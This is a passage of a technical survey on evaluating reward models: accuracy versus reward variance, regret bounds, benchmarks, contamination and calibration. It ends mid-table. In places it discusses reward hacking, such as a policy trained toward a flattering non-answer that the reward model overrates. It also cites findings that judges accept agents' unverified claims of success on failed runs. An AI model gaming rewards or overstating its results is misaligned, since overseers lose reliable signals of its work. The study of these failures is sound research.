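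Accuracy at predicting earlier Arena votes was the best guide to the final ratings, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. Giving more weight to the prompt categories where each reward model did worst raised the correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any category during training. How well a reward model ranked 20 existing language models barely predicted the final ratings. Scores on the original RewardBench, an older benchmark, were negatively correlated with them.

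Nine reward models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, and choosing the best of many measures tends to exaggerate how good it is. The differences between policies were also small. The best was rated 1216 and the worst 1172, which means users would choose the best over the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original language model, though the differences were within the margin of error. The worst policy was trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters.

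Wen and colleagues also found that accuracy on the original RewardBench predicted results fairly well. The studies probably disagree partly because they compared different ranges of reward models. Accuracy can distinguish a reward model trained on many corrupted labels from one trained on clean labels. When all the candidates score well on a benchmark, as they did in Frick and colleagues' study, their accuracies differ less, and other influences on training can easily outweigh the difference.

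### Which comparisons predict best

Wen and colleagues also tried different test sets to see which made accuracy most predictive. Using responses from the model the policy started from lowered the correlation for best-of-n from 0.75 to 0.64 and raised it for PPO from 0.61 to 0.65, which is within the margin of error. The source of responses may still matter, because all ten reward models learned from the same responses, so none was likely to be especially inaccurate on the policy's own responses, as the reward model in the 76% and 59% example was.

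The quality of the responses mattered more than their source. The most predictive comparisons were between a high-quality response and a middling one for PPO, and between a middling response and a poor one for best-of-n. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to PPO's stronger optimisation. PPO changes the policy more, so it produces more responses that the gold model scores highly, and ranking those responses correctly matters more.

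The category of the test prompts also mattered. For best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics, while accuracy in other categories had correlations of only 0.24 to 0.34. For PPO, even accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of only 0.15, possibly because the different kinds of prompt influence one another during training.

Using five responses per prompt instead of two improved prediction slightly, raising the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and to 0.67 for PPO. For a fixed total number of responses, adding responses per prompt was generally more useful than adding prompts. But ranking five responses takes more labels than ranking two, and with a fixed number of noisy labels, extra responses per prompt helped best-of-n a little and PPO hardly at all.

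Accuracy would be enough if a reward model's errors were pure noise. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Wen and colleagues compute numerically how accuracy then relates to d, the average gain in true quality for each extra point of score. Their equations simplify to

d = cos²(π(1 − a))

where a is the accuracy, between 0.5 and 1. An accuracy of 60% gives d = 0.10, 75% gives 0.50, and 90% gives 0.90. True quality would rise more slowly than the score but would never fall as optimisation continued.

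The experiments didn't fit this pattern. Gold scores hardly fell as n increased in best-of-n sampling when one reward model served as gold, but when another did, they fell for nearly all the substitutes, even where accuracy was similar. A fall means errors are more common among the responses the substitute scores highest than independent noise would produce, and average accuracy doesn't show where errors are concentrated.

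### Low reward variance slows training

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but policy-gradient training also depends on the size of the gaps between them. A language model assigns each possible output a number called a logit, and a function called softmax turns logits into probabilities. In a simplified model where each response has its own logit, training changes that logit at the rate

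π(y) · [r(y) − V]

where π(y) is the response's current probability, r(y) is its score, and V is the policy's average score.

Suppose a policy writes two responses with equal probability. If the reward model scores them 1 and 0, their logits move apart 50 times as fast as they would with scores of 0.51 and 0.49. Both pairs of scores rank the responses in the same order, but the *reward variance*, the average squared distance of a score from the mean score, V, is 0.25 for the first pair and 0.0001 for the second.

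Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the policy's expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

This holds for both the learned reward and the true reward. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. In the proof, low variance makes the gradient small and prevents it from growing quickly. The proof applies to ordinary language models but assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

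A policy can therefore learn more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. Suppose a reward model gives one good response a high score and ranks the other 999 backwards, as Top-only did on a smaller scale. It orders only 0.2% of pairs correctly, but the policy learns to write the good response fairly quickly if it already writes it sometimes. Razin and colleagues prove this for the simplified model with one logit per response. Best-of-n sampling, however, uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

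The experiment testing the theory used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward and a 2.8-billion-parameter language model as the policy. Five reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and other models' responses. The experiment also included a copy of the gold reward with scores shrunk by a factor of 1,000 on half the prompts, which had perfect accuracy but low variance. The table shows three of the five learned models and both versions of the gold reward.

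| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

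True quality, as measured by the gold reward, rose significantly more slowly with the shrunken gold reward than with less accurate reward models. During roughly the first pass through the training prompts, a learned reward model worked better than the unshrunken gold reward. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

Halfway through the first pass, the improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. Its correlation with the average of the two was higher, at 0.94. The negative correlation for accuracy is weak evidence about reward models in general, because only six were tested, including one designed to be accurate but to train the policy slowly. In repeat experiments, the correlation for variance fell to 0.41 with a smaller policy, and to 0.26 when that policy had first been fine-tuned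 on the reward models' training data. In that last experiment, the five learned reward models had nearly equal variances, so variance couldn't be used to distinguish them. Very low variance is a sign that training may be slow, but small differences in variance are a poor reason to choose one reward model over another.

### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on which responses the policy is likely to write. Suppose a programming question has two good answers, one in Python and one in Rust, and a reward model gives a high score only to the Python answer. A policy that almost never writes Python gets nearly the same low score for everything, so it learns very slowly. This policy would learn quickly from a reward model that gives a high score only to the Rust answer, but a policy that almost never writes Rust would learn very slowly from it. Razin and colleagues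 prove a general version of this result.

They also trained several small language models with four public reward models, whose scores on the original RewardBench ran from 65.4 to 90.9. Which reward model improved true quality the most depended on the language model. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest increases in the reward it assigned, but because it was inaccurate, those increases didn't lead to higher true quality. A leaderboard that gives each reward model one rank for all policies can't show these differences.

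### Whether normalising the scores helps

Rescaling the scores doesn't seem to solve the problem of low variance, even though multiplying them all by 10 multiplies the variance by 100. Razin and colleagues put the reward models on a common scale, using the mean and standard deviation of scores on 5,000 responses from the initial policy, and still found differences in training speed. They also found them when they instead divided the scores by the square root of the average variance within prompts. In preliminary experiments, multiplying the scores by a constant didn't change the results either. One reason may be that it amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient along with the useful signal.

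A single scaling factor can't help a reward model whose scores are well spread on some prompts and nearly equal on others. The shrunken gold reward was designed to have this uneven spread.

GRPO, another policy-gradient method, normally divides scores by their standard deviation within each prompt's group of responses. This should largely undo that shrinkage, but it also enlarges meaningless differences when all the responses to a prompt are about equally good. Razin and colleagues used GRPO only with the public reward models, so their experiments don't show how much normalising each prompt separately would have helped the shrunken gold reward.

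### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Accuracy counts every ranking error equally, but some errors do little damage in training and a few even speed it up. Shang and colleagues conclude this from how a policy's probabilities change during training.

Suppose a policy writes a mediocre response worth 0.8 with probability 0.1, and the best response, worth 1, with probability 0.001. All its other responses are worth −1, so its average reward is −0.818. The mediocre and best responses are both well above that average. But a logit grows at a rate proportional to its response's probability, so the mediocre response's logit initially grows 89 times as fast as the best response's. The policy soon writes the mediocre response almost every time. Its average reward is then close to 0.8, and training nearly stops.

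A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre response −1 prevents this. The best response is then the only one that scores above average, so the policy moves towards it directly. Shang and colleagues call this a beneficial error. They prove that the time it saves can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes that learning one response has no direct effect on the logits of the others. If the mediocre and best responses are similar, learning the mediocre one may help the policy reach the best.

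Two kinds of reward model error are usually harmless. If the model wrongly scores a response below the policy's average, training generally won't make that response more likely, so the error does no harm unless the response was one of the best. A wrong score for a response the policy almost never produces also has little effect at first.

The familiar harmful error is scoring a bad response above the best one, which can lead to reward hacking. Giving a bad response a middling score can also do harm, because a policy that already writes that response often may get stuck on it, just as it did with the mediocre response.

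The same problem can occur when a program gives partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier for the model, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easy one. Rewarding the model only when it followed both could teach it both. This pattern didn't hold for every pair of instructions, and partial credit sometimes worked when the stricter reward failed.

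### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues turned this analysis into a modified test, harm-aware accuracy. It counts a comparison as correct if

highest score among the rejected responses < max(score of the preferred response, policy's average score)

The average is over the policy's responses to the same prompt. Suppose this average is 2.0, and the reward model scores the preferred response 1.2 and the rejected one 1.5. The pair counts as an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because training is unlikely to make the rejected response more common. If the rejected response scored 2.5, the pair would count as an error under both measures.

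This rule can fail to count a serious mistake. If the preferred response is the best available, scoring it below the policy's average will train the policy to avoid it. A reward model can get a perfect result by scoring every response in the test below that average. An evaluator should therefore report ordinary accuracy as well.

The experiments used four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, 13 reward models, and ArmoRM as the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in true quality better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by it usually sacrificed less of the possible improvement. But its correlations with improvement were all below 0.4, and in some settings they were negative. With only 13 reward models, even a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.8. Better evidence comes from the similar trends found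 with another dataset, another gold reward, and a GPT model as the judge of the trained policies.

Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write didn't consistently improve the predictions. The choice of prompts made a clearer difference. Accuracy on examples from the policy's training set predicted the results much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark.

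### Low test error doesn't guarantee low regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that whether an accurate enough reward model avoids these problems depends on the test data. They measure test error as the average gap between the learned and true rewards. If the test data gives every possible case some probability, a low enough error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can achieve that error and still lead to a policy with high regret. Similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point.

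Suppose a policy writes a flattering non-answer once in 1,000 responses. The reward model scores it above everything else and makes no other mistakes. Only 0.2% of random pairs include the non-answer, so the reward model's accuracy is at least 99.8%. Best-of-16 sampling would choose the non-answer on 1.6% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 on 63%. With no KL penalty, the policy that maximises the score always writes it.

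A KL penalty helps only if it is strong enough. The policy with the highest penalised score writes the non-answer at least 13% of the time at β = 0.2, and almost always at β = 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used for PPO.

This result is compatible with the claim that errors on rare responses are benign, because the two concern different stages of training. Fluri and colleagues consider the policy that optimisation would eventually reach, while Shang and colleagues consider a limited period of training. The longer that period is, the rarer a response must be for Shang and colleagues' guarantee to apply, so an overrated response that is harmless in a short run can come to dominate in a long one.

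### What to measure before training

For best-of-n sampling, an evaluator can test the intended use directly by drawing n responses from the policy and checking the quality of the one the reward model scores highest. Frick and colleagues did this with up to 32 responses to problems with checkable answers. On one set of coding problems, the answers that many reward models scored highest began to get worse as the number of responses grew. A pairwise accuracy score would not have shown how many responses it took for this decline to start.

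Before policy-gradient training, the evaluator should sample several responses per prompt from the policy about to be trained and measure the variance of their rewards, which requires no human labels. Razin and colleagues used ten responses to each of 500 prompts. The share of prompts with almost no variance is worth reporting alongside the average, because a few prompts with widely spread scores can raise the average even when the policy would learn almost nothing on many others.

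Because labels cost money, it makes sense to use many of them on the responses that the reward model scores highest, which training will make more common. Having labelers compare each of these responses with a typical response to the same prompt tests whether training would move the policy toward better responses. The evaluator should report results for each category of prompt, including the one with the worst results, and repeat the test on new responses as the policy changes.

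If two strong reward models look about equally good, training a small policy on each is a better way to choose between them than relying on a few points of accuracy. The small policy should resemble the real one, since the best reward model can differ between policies. Training also has to continue well past the first gains, because a policy trained on a high-variance reward model can improve faster at first and then level off or get worse.

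## Reading reward model benchmarks and leaderboards

Training even a small policy on every available reward model would cost too much, so developers usually choose a shortlist from a public leaderboard. A leaderboard ranks reward models by their scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts and responses with labels showing which responses are better. Most of these scores are preference accuracies, so wrong labels distort them and they predict training results only roughly. Public rankings can also mislead because reward model builders can tune their models to the benchmark, and a model's lead may be due to chance.

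### What the main benchmarks contain

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), first released in 2024, set the format that most later benchmarks follow. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and covers chat, reasoning or safety. Some rejected responses are worse only in a subtle but checkable way, such as a bug in code. The benchmark scores reward models by preference accuracy.

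According to Zhilin Wang's *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025), the best reported accuracy on RewardBench was 97.8% by July 2025, which left little room to separate good models. Later benchmarks were designed to be harder or to test something else.

| Benchmark | Where the items come from | What earns a point |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Prompts and responses from existing tests | Preferring the chosen response of two |
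| RM-Bench | RewardBench's prompts, with responses that vary in style and length | Preferring the chosen response of two |
| RMB | Prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations | Agreeing with a language model judge |
| JudgeBench | Hard questions from knowledge, reasoning and coding tests | Preferring the correct response of two |
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly unpublished prompts from real users | Scoring the right response above three wrong ones |

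These tests are still in standard use. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, September 2026) evaluated a new design on RM-Bench, RMB, JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, and on the votes and checkable answers that Frick and colleagues had collected.

### How RewardBench 2 works

About 70% of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2 come from previously unpublished real conversations. Malik and colleagues checked the prompts for overlap with twenty widely used tests. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

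Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model trained on Skywork's large collection of cleaned preference data, ranked first in the 2025 results. LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter generative judge (a language model that assesses responses in words), ranked second.

| Domain | Prompts | The right response | Skywork V2 8B | LMUnit 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Makes no factual errors | 84.6 | 87.2 |
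| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 | 54.4 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the correct answer | 77.6 | 72.7 |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a harmful request | 96.7 | 91.3 |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | 98.4 | 96.8 |
| Ties | 102 | Is one of several equally good answers | 81.2 | 90.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 82.1 |

These are not current standings. The same results include Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which their developers have since replaced.

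How Malik and colleagues made the wrong responses affects what each domain can show. For Factuality, they told language models to insert subtle errors into some responses, and reward models detected these errors more easily than natural ones. For Focus, the wrong responses are answers to a version of the question that a language model had slightly altered. Each Safety item has one refusal and three responses that comply, so a reward model that favoured refusals everywhere would do well in this domain despite that fault.

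The Ties domain checks the gaps between scores as well as their order. For the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow", suppose a reward model gives red 3.0, green 2.5, blue 2.2 and the wrong answer, brown, 1.0. It passes the first check because every correct answer outscores every wrong one. It passes the second because the gap between correct and wrong answers (blue minus brown, 1.2) is larger than the gap among correct answers (red minus blue, 0.8). If it had given red 6.0, the gap among correct answers would have been 3.8, and it would have failed the second check. Training on those scores would push a policy to say "red" every time. The domain score is a weighted combination of the two checks.

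### Sampling error and the choice of average

A reward model that gets a share p of n independent prompts right has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 160 prompts and a score near 50%, this is 4 points, so the 95% interval extends about 8 points either way. For an average of six domains, the standard error is

(1/6) · √(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE₆²)

If we treat the Ties score as a simple proportion, Skywork's average of 84.1 and LMUnit's 82.1 each have a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the two models had answered separate sets of prompts, their 2-point difference would have a standard error of 1.5, and chance could easily produce it. They answered the same prompts, so the uncertainty in the difference is probably smaller. The difference would be significant at the usual 95% level if the errors in the two averages had a correlation of about 0.54 or more. Checking this requires both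 models' results on every prompt, which a leaderboard of averages doesn't provide.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the small domains. Precise instructions, mathematics and Ties hold under a quarter of the prompts but account for about nine tenths of the variance in Skywork's average. They also strongly affect the ranking, since one Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as one Focus prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro came fifth, with the best score in mathematics and the second best in precise instructions. If every prompt counted equally, it would fall to fourteenth among the 21 top models that Malik and colleagues list. Neither weighting is correct in general. A developer who needs a reward model for mathematics can ignore the average and use the mathematics score.

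On JudgeBench, the averaging rule determines whether Skywork's best model or o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model, scores higher. The official score weights every item equally, and by that rule Zhilin Wang measured Skywork's model at 82%, ahead of 80.9% for o3-mini-high. The Skywork paper weighted every category equally instead, which put Skywork's model slightly behind.

### Contamination and tuning to the test

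A benchmark is contaminated for a given model if the model's training data contains test items or close copies of them. Contamination can be accidental. In 2024 Skywork reached the top of RewardBench with models trained on a public collection of 80,000 preference pairs. Nathan Lambert, who led the work on the benchmark, then found that part of the collection overlapped with the test. The overlap came from Magpie, a dataset of prompts generated by a language model. Lambert thought Meta had probably trained that model on some of the test's prompts, which would explain why it reproduced them.

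Skywork released a second version of the collection without the pairs that shared long runs of words with RewardBench. In a rough comparison on RewardBench 2, which uses new prompts, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model scored 75.8 with the original data and 75.3 with the cleaned data, a difference well within sampling error. Training on the overlapping pairs apparently did little to improve the model's performance on other prompts.

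Filters of this kind catch only near-verbatim copies. Zhilin Wang points out that a paraphrased question would pass, and a multiple-choice question with its options reordered might too. He was mainly criticising the next generation of Skywork models, which beat earlier results on all seven tests in their paper. Accuracy rose from 86% to 96% on RM-Bench and from 74% to 89% on RMB. By his summary, the Skywork paper attributes the gains to 40 million preference pairs, compared with under 100,000 in earlier work, and to an efficient way of using human labels to guide automatic ones. He was sceptical because the developers had not released the data or used the models to train a policy.

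The data was not available, so the evidence is indirect. One part of JudgeBench has 154 items that end by asking the model to repeat its answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". This instruction has nothing to do with the question. Deleting it from the prompts, and the repeated letters from the responses, lowered the accuracy of the Skywork model with the most training data from 80.5% to 66.9%. Four other Skywork models of the same size fell by 4.6 to 5.9 points.

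That is good evidence that the model had learned something specific to this format, but not that it had seen the test. The model lost 21 items and its closest sibling lost 7, so the contrast rests on a small number of answers. These models compute their scores at the last token of a response, so repeating the answer near the end may help all of them, and this could explain the general drop. Zhilin Wang himself describes contamination as possible, not established.

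Developers can overfit to a benchmark even if the training data contains no test items. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good versions of a model and publishes the one with the highest score. If each score has an independent error of 1.1 points, the published score will be about 2 points too high on average. The real effect would be smaller because the versions would share many errors, but choosing data and settings by their benchmark results inflates the score further. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench were less closely related for other developers' models than for their own, which they had not tuned to the new benchmark. They suggest that other developers may have fitted their models to the first version.

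### Style, wording and the source of responses

A reward model's preference for surface features can raise or lower its benchmark score. Suppose a model adds one point to any response with headings and bullet points. It will choose a formatted wrong answer over a plain correct one whenever it rates the correct answer's content less than a point higher. But if the correct answer is the formatted one in half the pairs, the bonus helps on those, and the average score may look respectable. RM-Bench addresses this by varying the style and length of responses to RewardBench's prompts. Its most useful results are for pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style.

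The wording of the prompt can matter even more. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) turned questions about everyday morality into pairs of responses. INF-ORM-70B, which had scored 95.0 on the original RewardBench, chose the acceptable action in only 39.4% of pairs when every prompt used the same general question. When the prompt stated what kind of response to give, it got 99.6% right. The lower score therefore mostly measures whether the model could infer the task, not its moral judgment.

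Something similar probably happened in RewardBench 2. While building the Factuality domain, Malik and colleagues kept an item only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the labelled response as the most accurate. The same model later scored 73.3% on that domain. For each generative judge, they tried one prompt that asked for the best response and another that asked for a rating from 1 to 10, then reported the better result. This also gives these judges a slight advantage over models that output only a score.

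Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank text from their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models do, so a benchmark with responses from a single family of language models would favour reward models built on that family. RewardBench 2 reduces this bias by using responses from 20 different models.

### Testing models where they disagree

Two good reward models agree on most pairs, so most items in a fixed test say nothing about which is better. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, look only for pairs on which two models disagree as much as possible. They took 1,000 prompts from six existing tests, rewrote them to reduce contamination, and collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models. After rescaling each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1, they computed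 for every pair of responses

| [A(y₁) − A(y₂)] − [B(y₁) − B(y₂)] |

where A and B are the two models' scores. For example, one prompt asked what happens if a single lemming jumps off a cliff. Skywork V2 8B gave the shorter answer 0.907 and the longer one 0.319, a preference of 0.588 for the shorter. ArmoRM gave them 0.596 and 0.745, a preference of 0.149 for the longer. The discrepancy is 0.737.

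Luo and colleagues compared ten reward models two at a time. For each of the 45 matchups, they kept the ten response pairs with the largest discrepancies between the two models, 450 in total. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which response in each pair was better, and a model won if it agreed with Claude and its opponent didn't. They then ranked the models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the wins. Seven of the ten models also appear among the top results for RewardBench 2.

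| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Rank in the competition | Agreement with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B | 84.1 | 10 | 24.9% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 8B | 78.4 | 7 | 37.6% |
| QRM Gemma 27B | 76.7 | 2 | 74.8% |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 75.8 | 1 | 91.6% |
| Skywork V2 Llama 3B | 74.7 | 9 | 26.0% |
| URM Llama 8B | 73.9 | 4 | 49.9% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 73.1 | 6 | 44.1% |

The leader on RewardBench 2 came last, with an agreement rate of 24.9%. When this model disagreed most strongly with another, Claude usually agreed with the other model. That does not mean the leader is usually wrong, because in nearly every selected pair Claude agrees with one model and not the other, so the ten agreement rates average almost exactly 50%.

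The result may just reflect Claude's preferences. In several published examples, the Skywork V2 models preferred a shorter or plainer answer and Claude preferred a fuller one, so a judge that valued brevity might have ranked the Skywork models higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4-Plus agreed with Claude on about 95% of 200 pairs, but similar language models may share the same preferences. Agreement with people is better evidence, and the majority view of three human researchers matched Claude's on 94.5%. However, three researchers are a narrow sample of readers, and in two of the five published examples the text contradicts the printed scores about which model preferred which response.

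The rescaling step is a weaker point because a model's rank may depend partly on how its scores are spread. Suppose a reward model scores one nonsensical response −40 and everything else between 0 and 5. After rescaling, its ordinary scores all lie in the top ninth of the range, so the differences between them look small. The pairs selected for its matches will then mostly be those on which its opponents have the strongest preferences. The competition also can't reveal an error that all ten models share.

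The method's ranking was stable over five runs with different prompts and responses, while choosing ten pairs at random for each match gave much less stable ranks. The method is best seen as a search for bad failures, and its results don't contradict a high average on ordinary prompts. Those failures may matter more than the average when training will push a policy towards whatever the reward model overrates.

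Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 pairs selected this way and reported that its overall score on RewardBench 2 rose by 3.1 points. But the six domain scores they report average 56.8 before fine-tuning and 58.0 after, a gain of 1.2 points, or about one standard error.

### Newer tests change the order

Good results on chat prompts may not carry over to longer or more specialised work. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can pick the best of two, three or four research reports on the same question. The reports in each group are within 10% of one another in length, so a preference for long text does not help. Skywork V2 8B averaged 61.6%, slightly below the 63.8% of an older 70-billion-parameter reward model from Malik and colleagues, which it had beaten by 8 points on RewardBench 2. With only 331 groups of reports,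 this difference is too small to show which model is better at the task, but Skywork's 8-point lead did not carry over.

Seven large generative judges averaged between 64% and 79%, higher than any reward model that outputs only a score. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of design, because most of the judges were far larger than the reward models, and a generative judge with 7 billion parameters averaged 36%. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first overall, but it may have benefited from similarities to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which helped produce the labels. The ranking also changed with the number of candidates. GPT-4.1 was the best judge of pairs, at 92%, but found the best of three only 60% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 82% on pairs and 91% on sets of three.

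An even larger gap disappears on the personalised comparisons from Ma and colleagues. InternLM2-7B, an older reward model, scores 53.4 on RewardBench 2 in Wang and colleagues' results, about 30 points below Skywork V2 8B. On those comparisons, though, it chose the response written for the user's own criteria more often than Skywork did in two of three subject areas (71.7% against 67.0%, and 75.0% against 71.9%) and about as often in the third. Methods designed for personal preferences did no better, and one of them, PAL, stayed at about 50% in all three areas.

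Some recent benchmarks test how well models judge whole runs by AI agents that operate a computer. In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), three people labeled each of 1,019 runs as a success or a failure, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. Then 27 models judged the runs from the agent's written steps and the last five screenshots. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 89.7%, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 89.5%, a difference of about two runs. Opus 4.6 ranks first on balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight regardless of how many there are of each.

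On 284 especially hard runs, Opus 4.8's accuracy fell to 69.7%. About 70% of these runs were failures, so a judge that always answered "failure" would do as well. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving such a judge only 50%, and Opus 4.8 still scores 69.7%. GPT-5.4 has higher plain accuracy than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (63.0% against 59.2%) but lower balanced accuracy (63.0% against 68.1%). Sonnet accepted 91% of the successful runs but caught only 45% of the failures, so a policy trained on its verdicts would often earn reward for unfinished work.

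Most judges tended to accept failed runs as successful. Across all the models, wrong acceptances were three times as common as wrong rejections. Removing the agent's account of its steps changed far more verdicts than changing the screenshots did, which suggests that the judges often accepted a claim of success without checking it. Newer models may do better, but a text-only leaderboard would not show whether they do.

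### What a benchmark score is good for

Benchmarks are useful because they are quick to run and identify bad reward models. Running RewardBench 2 on an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 8 minutes. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train policies with 17 reward models, starting from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after training |
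|---|---|---|
| Three trained on deliberately reversed labels | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Nine built on the policy's own model family, with matching prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three built on a different version of Llama | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The benchmark scores separated the three corrupted models from the nine good ones but could not be used to rank the good ones, which all led to nearly the same result. The three models with the highest scores barely improved the policy, which Malik and colleagues attribute to these models having started from a different base model. They advise developers to train a reward model from their own base model, using the data and training settings of a high-scoring one, instead of downloading the finished model.

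Following the advice avoids the mismatch, though these experiments don't show that a better recipe leads to a better policy. Among the nine good models, adding Skywork's data to the original training data raised benchmark scores by several points, but the policies averaged 60.0 with the extra data and 60.1 without it. The benchmark score is more useful for best-of-n sampling, where it had a correlation of 0.87 with results on seven other tests across 113 reward models.

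Across 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 and on Frick and colleagues' human votes had a correlation of 0.89, but most of this agreement was about which models were bad. Without the three corrupted models, the correlation was about 0.46.

### Questions to ask of a leaderboard

- **What made the labelled response better?** If another language model decided, find out which one, and be wary of high scores for its relatives.
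- **Could the model have trained on the test?** Compare the date the test became public with the date of the training data. If the developer hasn't released the data, reword some items and see whether the score holds.
- **How large is the lead compared with its error?** Ask for results on each prompt and run a paired test. Without them, treat models within two or three points of each other on RewardBench 2 as tied.
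- **Does the order survive a different average?** Recalculate it with weights that match the intended use.
- **What would a trivial rule score?** Try always choosing the longer answer, always refusing or always answering "failure".
- **Who wrote the responses?** If they don't resemble the policy's own, label a few hundred pairs that do, and include some on which the leading candidates disagree.
- **Has anyone trained a policy on this reward model?** If so, check whether it started from a similar base model.

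## Checking calibration and uncertainty

Most benchmarks check only whether a reward model puts responses in the right order, not how far apart it scores them. The size of the gap matters too, because the Bradley-Terry formula turns it into a probability. A gap of 1.1 points means a predicted 75% chance that people will prefer the higher-scoring response. A reward model is *calibrated* if its predictions match people's choices, so that people prefer the higher-scoring response in about 75% of pairs with a gap near 1.1.

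Only the difference between two reward scores translates into a probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single score is not the probability that a response is correct, because adding a constant to every score changes none of the predictions. A developer who wants to block answers with less than a 90% chance of being correct must first fit a separate function that converts scores into probabilities.

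### Correcting an overconfident model

Suppose an evaluator collects many pairs with a score gap near 1.1 and finds that people prefer the higher-scoring response in only 62% of them. The formula gives 62% for a gap of 0.49, so the gaps are about 2.25 times too large. Dividing every score by 2.25 corrects them. This method is called *temperature scaling*, and the divisor is the temperature. Since real pairs have many different gaps, evaluators usually choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on held-out comparisons.

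Dividing rewards by a positive number doesn't change their ranking, so calibration can change while accuracy stays the same. Calibration matters when the size of the gap between two rewards matters, for example when a data filter sends uncertain pairs to human labellers.

A single temperature can correct only a uniform error of scale. If a model is overconfident about code and underconfident about chat, any single temperature leaves at least one of them miscalibrated, so each category is worth checking separately.

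### Four ways to measure calibration

A *reliability diagram* groups comparisons into bins by predicted probability and plots how often the prediction came true in each bin. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. If the model is overconfident, the observed frequencies are closer to 50% than the predicted probabilities are.

Many datasets list the preferred response first in every pair. Every bin of the reliability diagram then shows the first response winning 100% of the time, and even a calibrated model looks underconfident. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, avoids this by entering each pair twice, once in each order, with opposite labels. The two halves of the diagram then mirror each other, so readers need only one. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) shows only one half for its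 reward models on control tasks.

*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of pairs in the bin) × |observed frequency − average prediction|

If a model predicts 75% for 400 pairs where the observed frequency is 62%, and 90% for another 600 where it is 84%, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.4 × 0.13 + 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.088. The result depends on the choice of bins, and errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. A model that predicts 50% for every pair has an ECE of zero, even though it can't tell which option in a pair is preferred.

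The *Brier score* and *log loss* avoid that last problem because they also depend on how well the predictions separate likely outcomes from unlikely ones. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 or 0. Log loss is the average of −log(probability given to what happened), the same quantity that Bradley-Terry training minimises. Lower is better for both. For the pairs with a gap of 1.1, the results are:

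| Prediction | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
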